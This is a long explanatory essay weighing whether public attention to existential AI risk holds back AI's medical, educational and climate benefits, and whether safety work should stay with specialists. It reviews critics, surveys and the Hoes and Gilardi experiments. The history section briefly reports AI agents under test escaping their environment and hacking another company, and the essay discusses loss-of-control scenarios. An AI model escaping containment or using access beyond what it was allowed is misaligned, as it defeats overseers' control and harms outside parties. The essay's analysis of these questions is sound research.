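# Does attention to existential AI risk hold back AI's near-term benefits, and should safety work stay with specialists?

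## The dispute and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have warned of it loudly since about 2014, and other scientists, economists and policy groups have objected to the warnings for nearly as long. One objection is that attention to this risk holds back the good that AI could do now in medicine, education and climate work. Another is that AI safety is work for specialists and should not become a public cause. People often raise both objections together, and many add that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. These are different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

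### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It excludes disasters that humanity could outlive, however horrible, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that collapses after ten years. The same regime would count if nothing could ever dislodge it. The definition's exact boundaries remain unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, meaning the worth of the possible futures weighted by their probability.

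The usual existential worry about AI is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines this as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of control. A large body of this research addresses problems other than extinction, though much public argument treats extinction as nearly the field's only concern. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) documents this in a review of 383 papers, narrowed from nearly 2,800 candidates found by searching two large scholarly databases and following citations outward from 11 influential papers. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and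 outliers, which is ordinary reliability engineering. The review can't establish what share of the whole field works on extinction, because its search stopped in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where some safety researchers do much of their arguing.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means able to handle a wide variety of tasks. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers need a firmer definition. According to the National Law Review, California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a state department must review the definition every year. A program that only reads skin photographs can be very useful without being anywhere near the frontier, and a rule about frontier models may never apply to it.

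Present harms are the damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and deepfakes (fabricated recordings of people doing or saying things they never did). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Crawford and Calo (2016) recount in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that the software wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Present harms partly overlap with the concerns of AI safety. Bengio and colleagues include scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the risks they assess, but leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous year's edition covered.

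Near-term benefits are gains from AI systems that exist or are close to use. In medicine, Crawford and Calo mention programs that identify skin changes typical of early-stage cancer. Their closest climate example is a modest one, AI that lowers the energy bills of data centres, which also cuts emissions wherever fossil fuels supply the power. In education, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) describes interactive tutors for science, mathematics and languages that adapt to each pupil, which a teacher with thirty children in the room can rarely do. A panel of 17 experts wrote this report, usually called the AI100 report, for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford University. All three examples are a decade old, so critics of the warnings could point to real benefits from the start.

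Talk of extinction might conceivably cause lost benefits or neglected harms, which need different remedies. Patients lose a benefit when their clinic goes without a cancer detector that works, and the clinic ought to use more AI. If a court keeps using a biased risk score because nobody examines it, defendants suffer a neglected harm, and the court ought to use less AI, or at least examine what it has more closely.

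### Two claims

The benefits claim is that public and political attention to existential risk causes society to get fewer near-term benefits from AI than it otherwise would. The specialist claim is a recommendation that AI safety work stay with specialists.

Suppose a hospital board reads about machines that might end humanity and so shelves a scan-reading program that poses no such risk. Patients lose out, and the benefits claim is true of that hospital. But this doesn't show that the board should have heard less about AI. It may have known too little, and a wider and better public discussion would have helped. The AI100 panel held roughly this position. It warned that a society that met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion" would slow it down, and it also called for a vigorous and informed debate about how to steer AI.

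The specialist claim could be justified even if the benefits claim were entirely false. Engineers and regulators look after the structural safety of aircraft with hardly any public campaigning, and nobody thinks that fear of metal fatigue is keeping people from flying. Someone could want the same arrangement for AI while believing that hospitals and schools buy their software regardless of the headlines. Either of two worries about publicity could justify this position. Publicity might be an attention hazard, a danger created by drawing notice to a powerful idea, because some of those who notice it will pursue it. It might also cause polarisation, where opinion sorts along party lines and one side opposes whatever the other supports.

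Some people reject both claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from today's harms up to extinction, says many safety researchers do this work because they expect so much good from AI. It also calls for involving policymakers, ethicists, social scientists and the broader public. Crawford and Calo don't fit either claim well. They think fears about the future distract researchers, but their concern is that systems already in hospitals and courtrooms get too little scrutiny, not that AI's benefits are delayed. They also want sociologists, lawyers, philosophers and the affected communities involved.

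### How attention could cost benefits

Attention to risk could hold back AI's near-term benefits in three ways: displacement, deterrence and delay. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, described all three, though not by name, in a 2016 press release. It argued that alarm about AI distracts attention from its benefits, "spooks policymakers and the public", and so erodes support for research, development and adoption. The release offers no measurements to support this prediction, and each part of it would need its own kind of evidence.

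Displacement means that attention to risk takes time, money or political effort that would otherwise have gone to AI's benefits. This can happen only if both draw on the same resources. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The gift displaced medical AI only if Musk would otherwise have funded medical AI, or if the researchers who took the grants would otherwise have worked on it. When an argument rests on scarce resources, it also matters where the freed resources would go. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend the bulk of their time and energy on more urgent AI risks. That would shift effort towards other harms, so even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that attention to existential risk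 has held back AI's benefits in areas such as medicine or education.

Deterrence works through fear, which makes people and institutions refuse or postpone useful AI, but it is hard to know what they are afraid of. A patient who declines an AI diagnosis after reading about biased software or leaked medical records is reacting to a present harm, so the case doesn't support the claim that attention to existential risk holds back AI's benefits. Uptake can also be slow for reasons other than fear. In 2016, the AI100 panel observed that clinical AI had been slow to leave the laboratory, and its proposed remedies included better ways to share data and the removal of regulatory and commercial obstacles.

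Delay occurs when concern about the risk leads to rules or pauses that slow the systems that would bring the benefits. The same panel feared that poorly informed regulation would stifle innovation or drive it to other countries. How much a rule delays the benefits depends on what it restricts. A halt to training frontier models would not affect a tutoring program already in the classroom, but it could delay a better tutor that depends on the next model.

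Attention to risk may also add to AI's benefits. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. If so, people who press developers to fix such faults are helping useful AI spread. The claim that attention to risk holds back benefits must therefore be about its net effect, weighing hospitals that hesitate to buy AI against those that buy with more confidence.

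### What "specialised" can mean

"Leave safety to the specialists" may refer to who is warned, who decides, or how research is organised. These questions can have different answers. With medicines, for example, every patient gets a leaflet listing the side effects, a regulator decides whether the drug may be sold, and both toxicology departments and drug companies do safety research. A person could support expert control over licensing and still strongly object to hiding the leaflet from patients.

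In AI, people disagree about whom to warn. Some would brief officials and researchers, while others would campaign in the street. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, is unusually definite about who decides, requiring the agreement of both experts and the public. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in".

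The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describes the necessary work as interdisciplinary, running from economics, law and philosophy to computer security. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh go further. They would reconnect AI safety with the older practice of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe, partly because they think a field defined by extinction excludes researchers who share its aims but not its forecasts. This is an argument against one kind of specialisation, and it doesn't settle whether the public should hear the warnings or who should make the final decisions.

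### From 2014 to late 2026

In 1951, long before the present dispute, Alan Turing voiced the worry that machines could take control. Such worries reached a wide public in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking issued a warning with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The open letter from the Future of Life Institute followed in January 2015. It was mild in tone, and mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty as well as "potential pitfalls". Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between two groups, and members of both signed it. One group feared superintelligence, and the other, which included the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought one-sided coverage was giving the field a bad name.

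ITIF replied in January 2016 by giving its annual Luddite Award, named after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the computing profession, called the awards dumb. That September the AI100 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and warned that fear could slow useful AI and even hinder work on making it safe. At least four of the panel's 17 members, including Etzioni, had signed the 2015 letter, and another, Ryan Calo, published the *Nature* article with Kate Crawford a month later, so these were hardly two hostile camps. The panel also reported that each AI system took years to build for one particular task, but general-purpose models have since made that description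 out of date.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. In May, hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that futuristic scenarios were drawing attention away from current problems, and *Nature* published an editorial making a similar argument in June. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety hosts the statement, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

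Governments began holding summits on AI safety that November, but by the Paris meeting in February 2025 policymakers had moved away from existential risk, a change Brookings welcomed. Campaigners turned to the public instead, with a book for general readers, protests, and the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, about twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter.

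Events in 2026 have weakened one of the critics' premises, that the danger is remote. In July 2025 Brookings still dismissed the idea that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI could soon become capable of improving itself. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. In its share prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

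## The argument that talk of catastrophe displaces AI's benefits

Among versions of this argument that discuss AI's benefits, the fullest comes from medical ethics. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) liken warnings about AI to the Buddhist tale of a hare that mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the earth and starts a stampede. They mainly object that headlines about extinction divert attention from the harm AI does now, but they also think the warnings leave out what AI could do for patients.

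They call these gains X-Benefits, short for existential benefits, to match X-Risk, their term for existential risk. They explain the term through examples, nearly all of them medical. In 2020 the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could accurately predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most drugs work by binding to proteins, so knowing their shapes may speed up the search for new drugs. Researchers using AI have also found two antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, which kill some of the worst disease-causing bacteria, including strains resistant to earlier drugs. Other systems pick out high-risk scans that a radiologist might miss, or decode brain activity so that severely ill people can communicate again.

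Jecker and colleagues argue that halting or slowing AI could deprive people of such gains. They accept that a moratorium on advanced AI could in principle spare narrow systems built for one purpose, but they doubt that anyone could tell in practice which research is dangerous. That argument is about delay, and the displacement claim appears more plainly in a University of Washington press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which reports them as saying that a fixation on catastrophe can divert attention from AI's uses in medicine. Lost benefits are a side argument even for these critics, who have developed it furthest. When Jecker, Atuire and colleagues summarised their paper in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they wrote only about neglected harms.

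### Are the benefits as likely as the risks?

Jecker and colleagues concede that the odds are hard to quantify, but they think it reasonable to call X-Benefits at least as likely, and as worth considering, as X-Risks. They give no figures for either. If a new antibiotic counts as an X-Benefit, the claim is true, because halicin already exists and no existential catastrophe has happened. But an antibiotic matters so much less than human extinction that comparing their odds tells us little. A benefit on the scale of an existential risk would have to improve humanity's prospects drastically and permanently, as an end to infectious disease might. Nobody has a solid estimate of how likely AI is to produce such a benefit.

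Estimates of AI's dangers are easier to find than estimates of its benefits, but they don't help compare the two. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on which AI risks matter most and how severe they could become. For a comparable estimate of benefits, the same experts would need to judge those too.

Jecker and colleagues could have made a stronger argument. They list antibiotic resistance among the non-AI existential risks, alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. If they are right, an AI that kept supplying new antibiotics would lower an existential risk, so the comparison would have existential risk on both sides. They do make this point about climate change, saying that AI might speed up green technology, though they add that its energy use might raise emissions.

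Even a sound comparison of odds wouldn't show how much people should talk about catastrophe, because it leaves out how far the talk changes those odds. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of producing a new class of antibiotics, however many people warn about extinction. Fewer warnings then wouldn't improve the chance of getting the drugs, even if extinction is far less likely.

Jecker and colleagues also support the argument by pointing to a "negativity bias" in ethics guidance. The term comes from a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which found more references to avoiding harm than to doing good in 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI. Jecker and colleagues suggest that the bias may be Western, since a 2023 Ipsos poll found people most nervous about AI in mainly English-speaking countries and least nervous in Japan, Korea and eastern Europe.

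The count is weak evidence that talk of extinction displaces AI's benefits. Avoiding harm includes avoiding biased decisions and leaks of private data, so the documents could contain many warnings without mentioning extinction. They also predate the surge of public warnings in 2023. Guidance of this kind exists largely to prevent harm, so one would expect it to focus less on benefits. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* offers a psychological explanation, which is that cognitive mechanisms may lead ethicists to see pressing moral problems in more AI developments than they should.

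The Asilomar Principles are a counterexample as well. They came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which has done as much as anyone to publicise existential risk. Yet they call for both "shared benefit" and "shared prosperity", according to *AI4People*, a comparison of ethical frameworks for AI. The Ipsos poll doesn't suggest that the public had forgotten the benefits either. Across 31 countries, 54% of people said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must hold both views.

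The published replies mostly discussed justice. The philosophy archive PhilArchive lists five commentaries on the article. In one of them, *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), Tumilty sides with Jecker and colleagues and accuses people who prioritise the far future of letting uncertain benefits to future generations outweigh concrete harm to people alive now. Paolo Corsico defends asking who is making an argument and what they stand to gain, which is relevant to Jecker and colleagues' complaint that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead debates on AI ethics. In their reply, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), Jecker and colleagues concentrate on the tension between existential risk and justice in the present because many commentators had raised it.

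### Finite attention

A critic who says that one subject crowds out another needs to explain why there isn't room for both. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

Proponents of this argument say that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. Attention is limited too, and because people take cues from one another about what deserves it, a whole society can end up focused on the same issue. The threat of extinction is a strong candidate for that focus because it is so severe. Laws written with that threat in mind may then suit other problems badly. For instance, limits on releasing open-source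 models make sense if the danger is an AI that escapes human control, but they could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

Richards and colleagues add that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their case also depends on the claim that work on present harms protects against later disasters. For example, people who learn to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would be harder for a superintelligent system to recruit as helpers. In their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan agree that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction, but conclude that people should discuss both current problems and extinction risk.

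The argument about benefits has no such overlap to support it. A better cancer detector does little to stop an AI from escaping control, so a society that gave all its attention to cancer detectors would neglect the larger danger. Someone who uses this model to defend AI's benefits can show only an ordinary competition for time and money, in which each side can complain about the other.

Richards and colleagues also don't include AI's benefits among the things they expect to lose out. They list AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity, along with climate change, pandemics and migration. They write that many people in AI ethics dismiss progress in AI so broadly that they prevent a balanced discussion of what it could do for society. These people are mostly critics of AI's present harms rather than people who warn of catastrophe.

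A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main charges in it. One is that the doomsday story feeds a race between nations, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The other is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The claim about investment is a problem for anyone worried about lost benefits, because more money for AI should, if anything, bring those benefits sooner.

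### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, turned scattered complaints about distraction into a formal argument they could test. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has them, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a large stake in the answer, but the group's evidence is public and readers can check it.

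For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has risen sharply | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established, since money can support work on both |
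| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | They are prominent, but not alone | Their existing power and wealth are likelier causes | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Evidence suggests that companies use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

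They note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They compare AI executives with tobacco and energy companies, which also dominated debates about their products, but did so by playing down the dangers. On how companies frame the debate, they point to Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", as a sign that companies worry a great deal about present faults. Their main political example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

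They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data may do little to reduce existential risk. They also cite Grunewald, who found signs that attention to present harms had held steady or grown.

Their claim that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the alarm is a good explanation for why the two rose together. Their factual evidence is weaker. A chief executive's response to one embarrassing product is a poor guide to what the company's lobbyists discuss with legislators, and California has adopted a law on frontier developers since Newsom's veto. At most, they show that critics haven't proved the distraction, and they considered only distraction from AI's present harms, not from its benefits. A legislature could pass laws against deepfakes and still do nothing to help hospitals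 use AI.

### The argument rebuilt for benefits

An argument about lost benefits needs different premises. Put together from the critics' various points, it runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk wins attention from the public and politicians.
2. That attention would otherwise have gone to AI's benefits, and not to unrelated topics.
3. When AI's benefits get less attention, society gets fewer of them.
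4. The lost benefits outweigh whatever the attention to risk achieves.

The first three give the benefits claim, by way of displacement. Anyone who also wants people to talk less about catastrophe needs the fourth.

Hardly anyone disputes that the warnings get noticed. The philosopher Price (2024) notes in *Big bang, low bar* that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The best objection comes from Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng, in another commentary on Jecker and colleagues. They argue that existential risk dominates the conversation but lacks matching funding or practical programmes, and that people often mention it only as a cautionary note. They would use the attention it attracts to interest people in AI ethics as a whole.

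A defender of the argument can reply that public discussion matters too, since a minister who spends a speech on extinction has less time for hospitals. That is fair, but the possible loss is then smaller. If talk of catastrophe attracts little funding, it can't have taken many grants from cancer researchers, and the damage is limited to what speeches and newspaper articles can affect.

### Where the attention comes from

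*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) suggests that critics of the warnings seem to assume people cannot attend to AI's risks and its benefits at the same time. An article about extinction may draw readers away from football or a royal wedding rather than from news of AI's benefits. The reply, following Richards and colleagues, is that attention is limited within each subject area. A technology editor has a few slots a week for AI and a parliamentary committee has a few hearings, so a discussion of AI's dangers may well replace one about its use in medicine.

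Whether talk of catastrophe displaces talk of AI's benefits depends on whether total coverage of AI grows. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI a month, five of them on medical uses. If four of the 20 are now about extinction, the paper may drop one of the medical stories. But if interest in AI grows so much that the paper runs 30 stories, eight on extinction and six on medicine, readers get more about medicine than before, even though its share has fallen from 25% to 20%. A falling share is therefore poor evidence of displacement. Hoes and Gilardi have used experiments to test a related but different question, whether reading about existential risk lowers people's concern about present harms.

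If the warnings stopped, attention might shift to present harms, as Brookings and other critics would like. The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* says AI could help with climate change, pandemics and inequality, but it calls for attention to different risks, not to those benefits.

The argument is hardest to apply to a story that covers both AI's dangers and its benefits. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues showed how easily an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules could be used to design chemical weapons. The system generated thousands of candidates, some of them potentially deadlier than known agents. Anyone who reads about this learns that AI can design both drugs and poisons, so it makes no sense to count their attention as going only to the risks or only to the benefits.

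Whether the story took attention away from AI's benefits depends on what the editor would have printed instead. A newspaper with no plans to write about drug design may have run the story only because of the weapons, in which case its readers learned about a benefit they would otherwise never have heard of. If the editor had commissioned a feature on new medicines, and the weapons took up the headline and most of the text, the benefit did lose attention. Some readers might come away afraid of drug-design software altogether, but that would be deterrence rather than displacement, and it could happen even if the medicines got plenty of space. Talk of catastrophe therefore displaces benefits in some stories but not others, and counting articles about danger won't show which kind is more common.

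The same experiment lends some support to Jecker and colleagues' doubts about sparing narrow AI, because the system was dangerous even though it had a single, specialised medical purpose.

### Whether benefits depend on attention

Jecker and colleagues' own examples are the best objection to the third premise. AlphaFold, halicin and abaucin all appeared after the first big wave of warnings in 2014. The head of DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a person can evidently worry about extinction and still lead such work. Researchers look for antibiotics because patients need them and because funding and tools are available, and none of that requires much public interest in AI.

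These successes don't show what else might have happened in a calmer public debate. The premise is also more plausible for benefits that depend on public decisions. A laboratory can find a molecule without much help from politicians, but somebody in government usually has to take an interest before hospitals share their records, or schools buy tutoring software and train teachers to use it. A health minister who spends the year focused on extinction risk might well put off a law on medical data.

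Even so, more attention to AI's benefits would often do little to deliver them. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 World Economic Forum report according to which about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access and the average household produced no digital data. AI systems trained on data from elsewhere may serve those households poorly, and more press coverage of AI would not connect them to the internet. The cost of treatment is another obstacle, because an AI's recommendation doesn't help a patient who can't afford to follow it. Fleck (2024), in *AI diagnoses terminal illness care limits*, points out that advances in medical technology save lives but cost more than health systems can sustain and make the allocation of care less just. Hongnan Ye, in a further commentary, calls health inequity an urgent matter whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI.

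### What the attention buys

Richards and colleagues support the fourth premise by comparing existential risk from AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. People usually judge the importance of a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, so the risk outranks everything else. Richards and colleagues argue that nobody acts on this reasoning. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it and put more effort into more likely problems, such as the need for clean energy. Richards and colleagues would treat AI the same way, with some research on extinction but no place among the world's top priorities.

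Price's answer to *Nature* is the strongest objection. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100.

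Price uses the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. A single flight is an odd comparison for the future of humanity, but it makes the limit lenient, since a crash kills a few hundred people at most. Evan Hubinger's estimate of above 10% is more than a million times higher than Price's limit. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above the limit.

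This is also why Price thinks the comparison with Pascal fails. He accepts that a rule based on tiny probabilities could forbid almost anything, but says the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but don't put a number on it. By Price's reasoning, the burden of proof is on them, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do so much more harm than wrongly discussing it. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as fearmongering, though he doesn't claim that it is real.

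Price shows that the risk deserves public discussion, but not how much it deserves or whether discussion makes anyone safer. The fourth premise depends on both points. If public attention lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, given about eight billion people alive and not counting future generations. The premise would then hold only if the displaced benefits were worth more than that. If attention doesn't lower the chance, or raises it by intensifying the race that *Nature*'s editors feared, then even a small loss of benefits is too much. Critics and defenders of the warnings mostly argue about how likely a catastrophe is, but a person could accept Hubinger's figure and still believe that headlines do nothing to reduce it.

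## Evidence from surveys, searches and news on public attention

Talk of extinction displaces AI's benefits only if it takes attention those benefits would otherwise have received. Few researchers have looked for this effect directly. More have studied whether warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI does now. Their work is still useful here because anyone studying lost benefits would face the same measurement problems.

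### An experiment with frightening headlines

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 the two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results.

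The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about useful things AI can do. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in people's answers would come from the content rather than a newspaper's tone or politics.

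Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, or how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three scales in Study 3.

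People who read the frightening headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. If attention to extinction distracts from present harms, the same readers should have rated those harms lower. The table gives the change in their ratings of present harms, with P-values in brackets. A P-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values for the number of hypotheses they tested.

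| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven estimates, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, goes the way the critics would expect. It missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance by 0.001, which is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason is that Study 3 had more participants and their ratings rose slightly, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. That result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 among Americans. However, Study 3 recruited nobody in Britain, and the article doesn't give separate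 British results for Study 2, so some effect in Britain remains possible.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair conclusion and more cautious than their paper's title. When the paper was published, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

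Others have drawn a stronger conclusion from the experiments, that the public cares more about the present. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Respondents did rate existential risks as less likely than present ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to express the difference in impact, since it would be odd to think that extinction matters no more than biased hiring software.

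The experiments also measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines, whereas critics of the warnings usually have in mind years of speeches and front-page stories, whose effects might build up or wear off. The participants came from Prolific, an online study platform, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology but were not representative of either country.

### Ratings, rankings and time

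Hoes and Gilardi also collected data that could be used to test the claim about benefits. Their participants rated AI's benefits, and the article charts those ratings for all four groups in Study 3. Benefits scored higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. But the text gives no estimate of whether the existential headlines lowered people's belief in the benefits, which is the most relevant result here. The researchers also asked how important other social issues were, and had people rank outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood, but the article doesn't report those results. The data are public, so others could calculate the missing results.

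The ranking task matters because it makes people choose between concerns. Rating scales let them call everything important, so they can't show one concern displacing another. Suppose a woman rates AI's medical benefits 8 out of 10 and the risk of extinction 3. After reading frightening headlines, she raises the risk to 7 and leaves the benefits at 8. Her ratings show no displacement, but if her member of parliament asked her which of the two to spend the afternoon on, she might now say extinction, when a week earlier she would have said medicine.

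Rankings force that choice, but when one item moves up, another has to move down, even if the person cares about it as much as ever. Time is a better measure because it is limited, yet the total a person spends on AI can still grow, as can a newspaper's coverage of it.

Only some polls make people choose between risks. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of people agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which they could do without ranking AI against other risks. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Anyone who named AI could name only two other causes.

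Forced-choice survey results are easy to overinterpret. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* treats a survey of AI researchers as a corrective to media hype because only 3% said an out-of-control AI worried them most. But no topic was chosen by a large share of researchers, with malicious use at 11%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. A researcher who ranked extinction second would have been counted the same as one who didn't mention it.

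Among those who disagreed with the 2023 statement, 36% said other priorities were more important, and climate change came up especially often. These people see AI risk as competing for priority with other dangers rather than with AI's near-term benefits, such as better cancer detection.

### Worry and attention

The "finite pool of worry" theory in psychology holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested this against a related idea, that attention is what is limited. It used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, because the pandemic suddenly gave people in the United States, Italy and China a large new worry.

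As people paid more attention to the pandemic and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team's earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In the surveys, people whose worry about COVID-19 grew tended to become more worried about climate change too.

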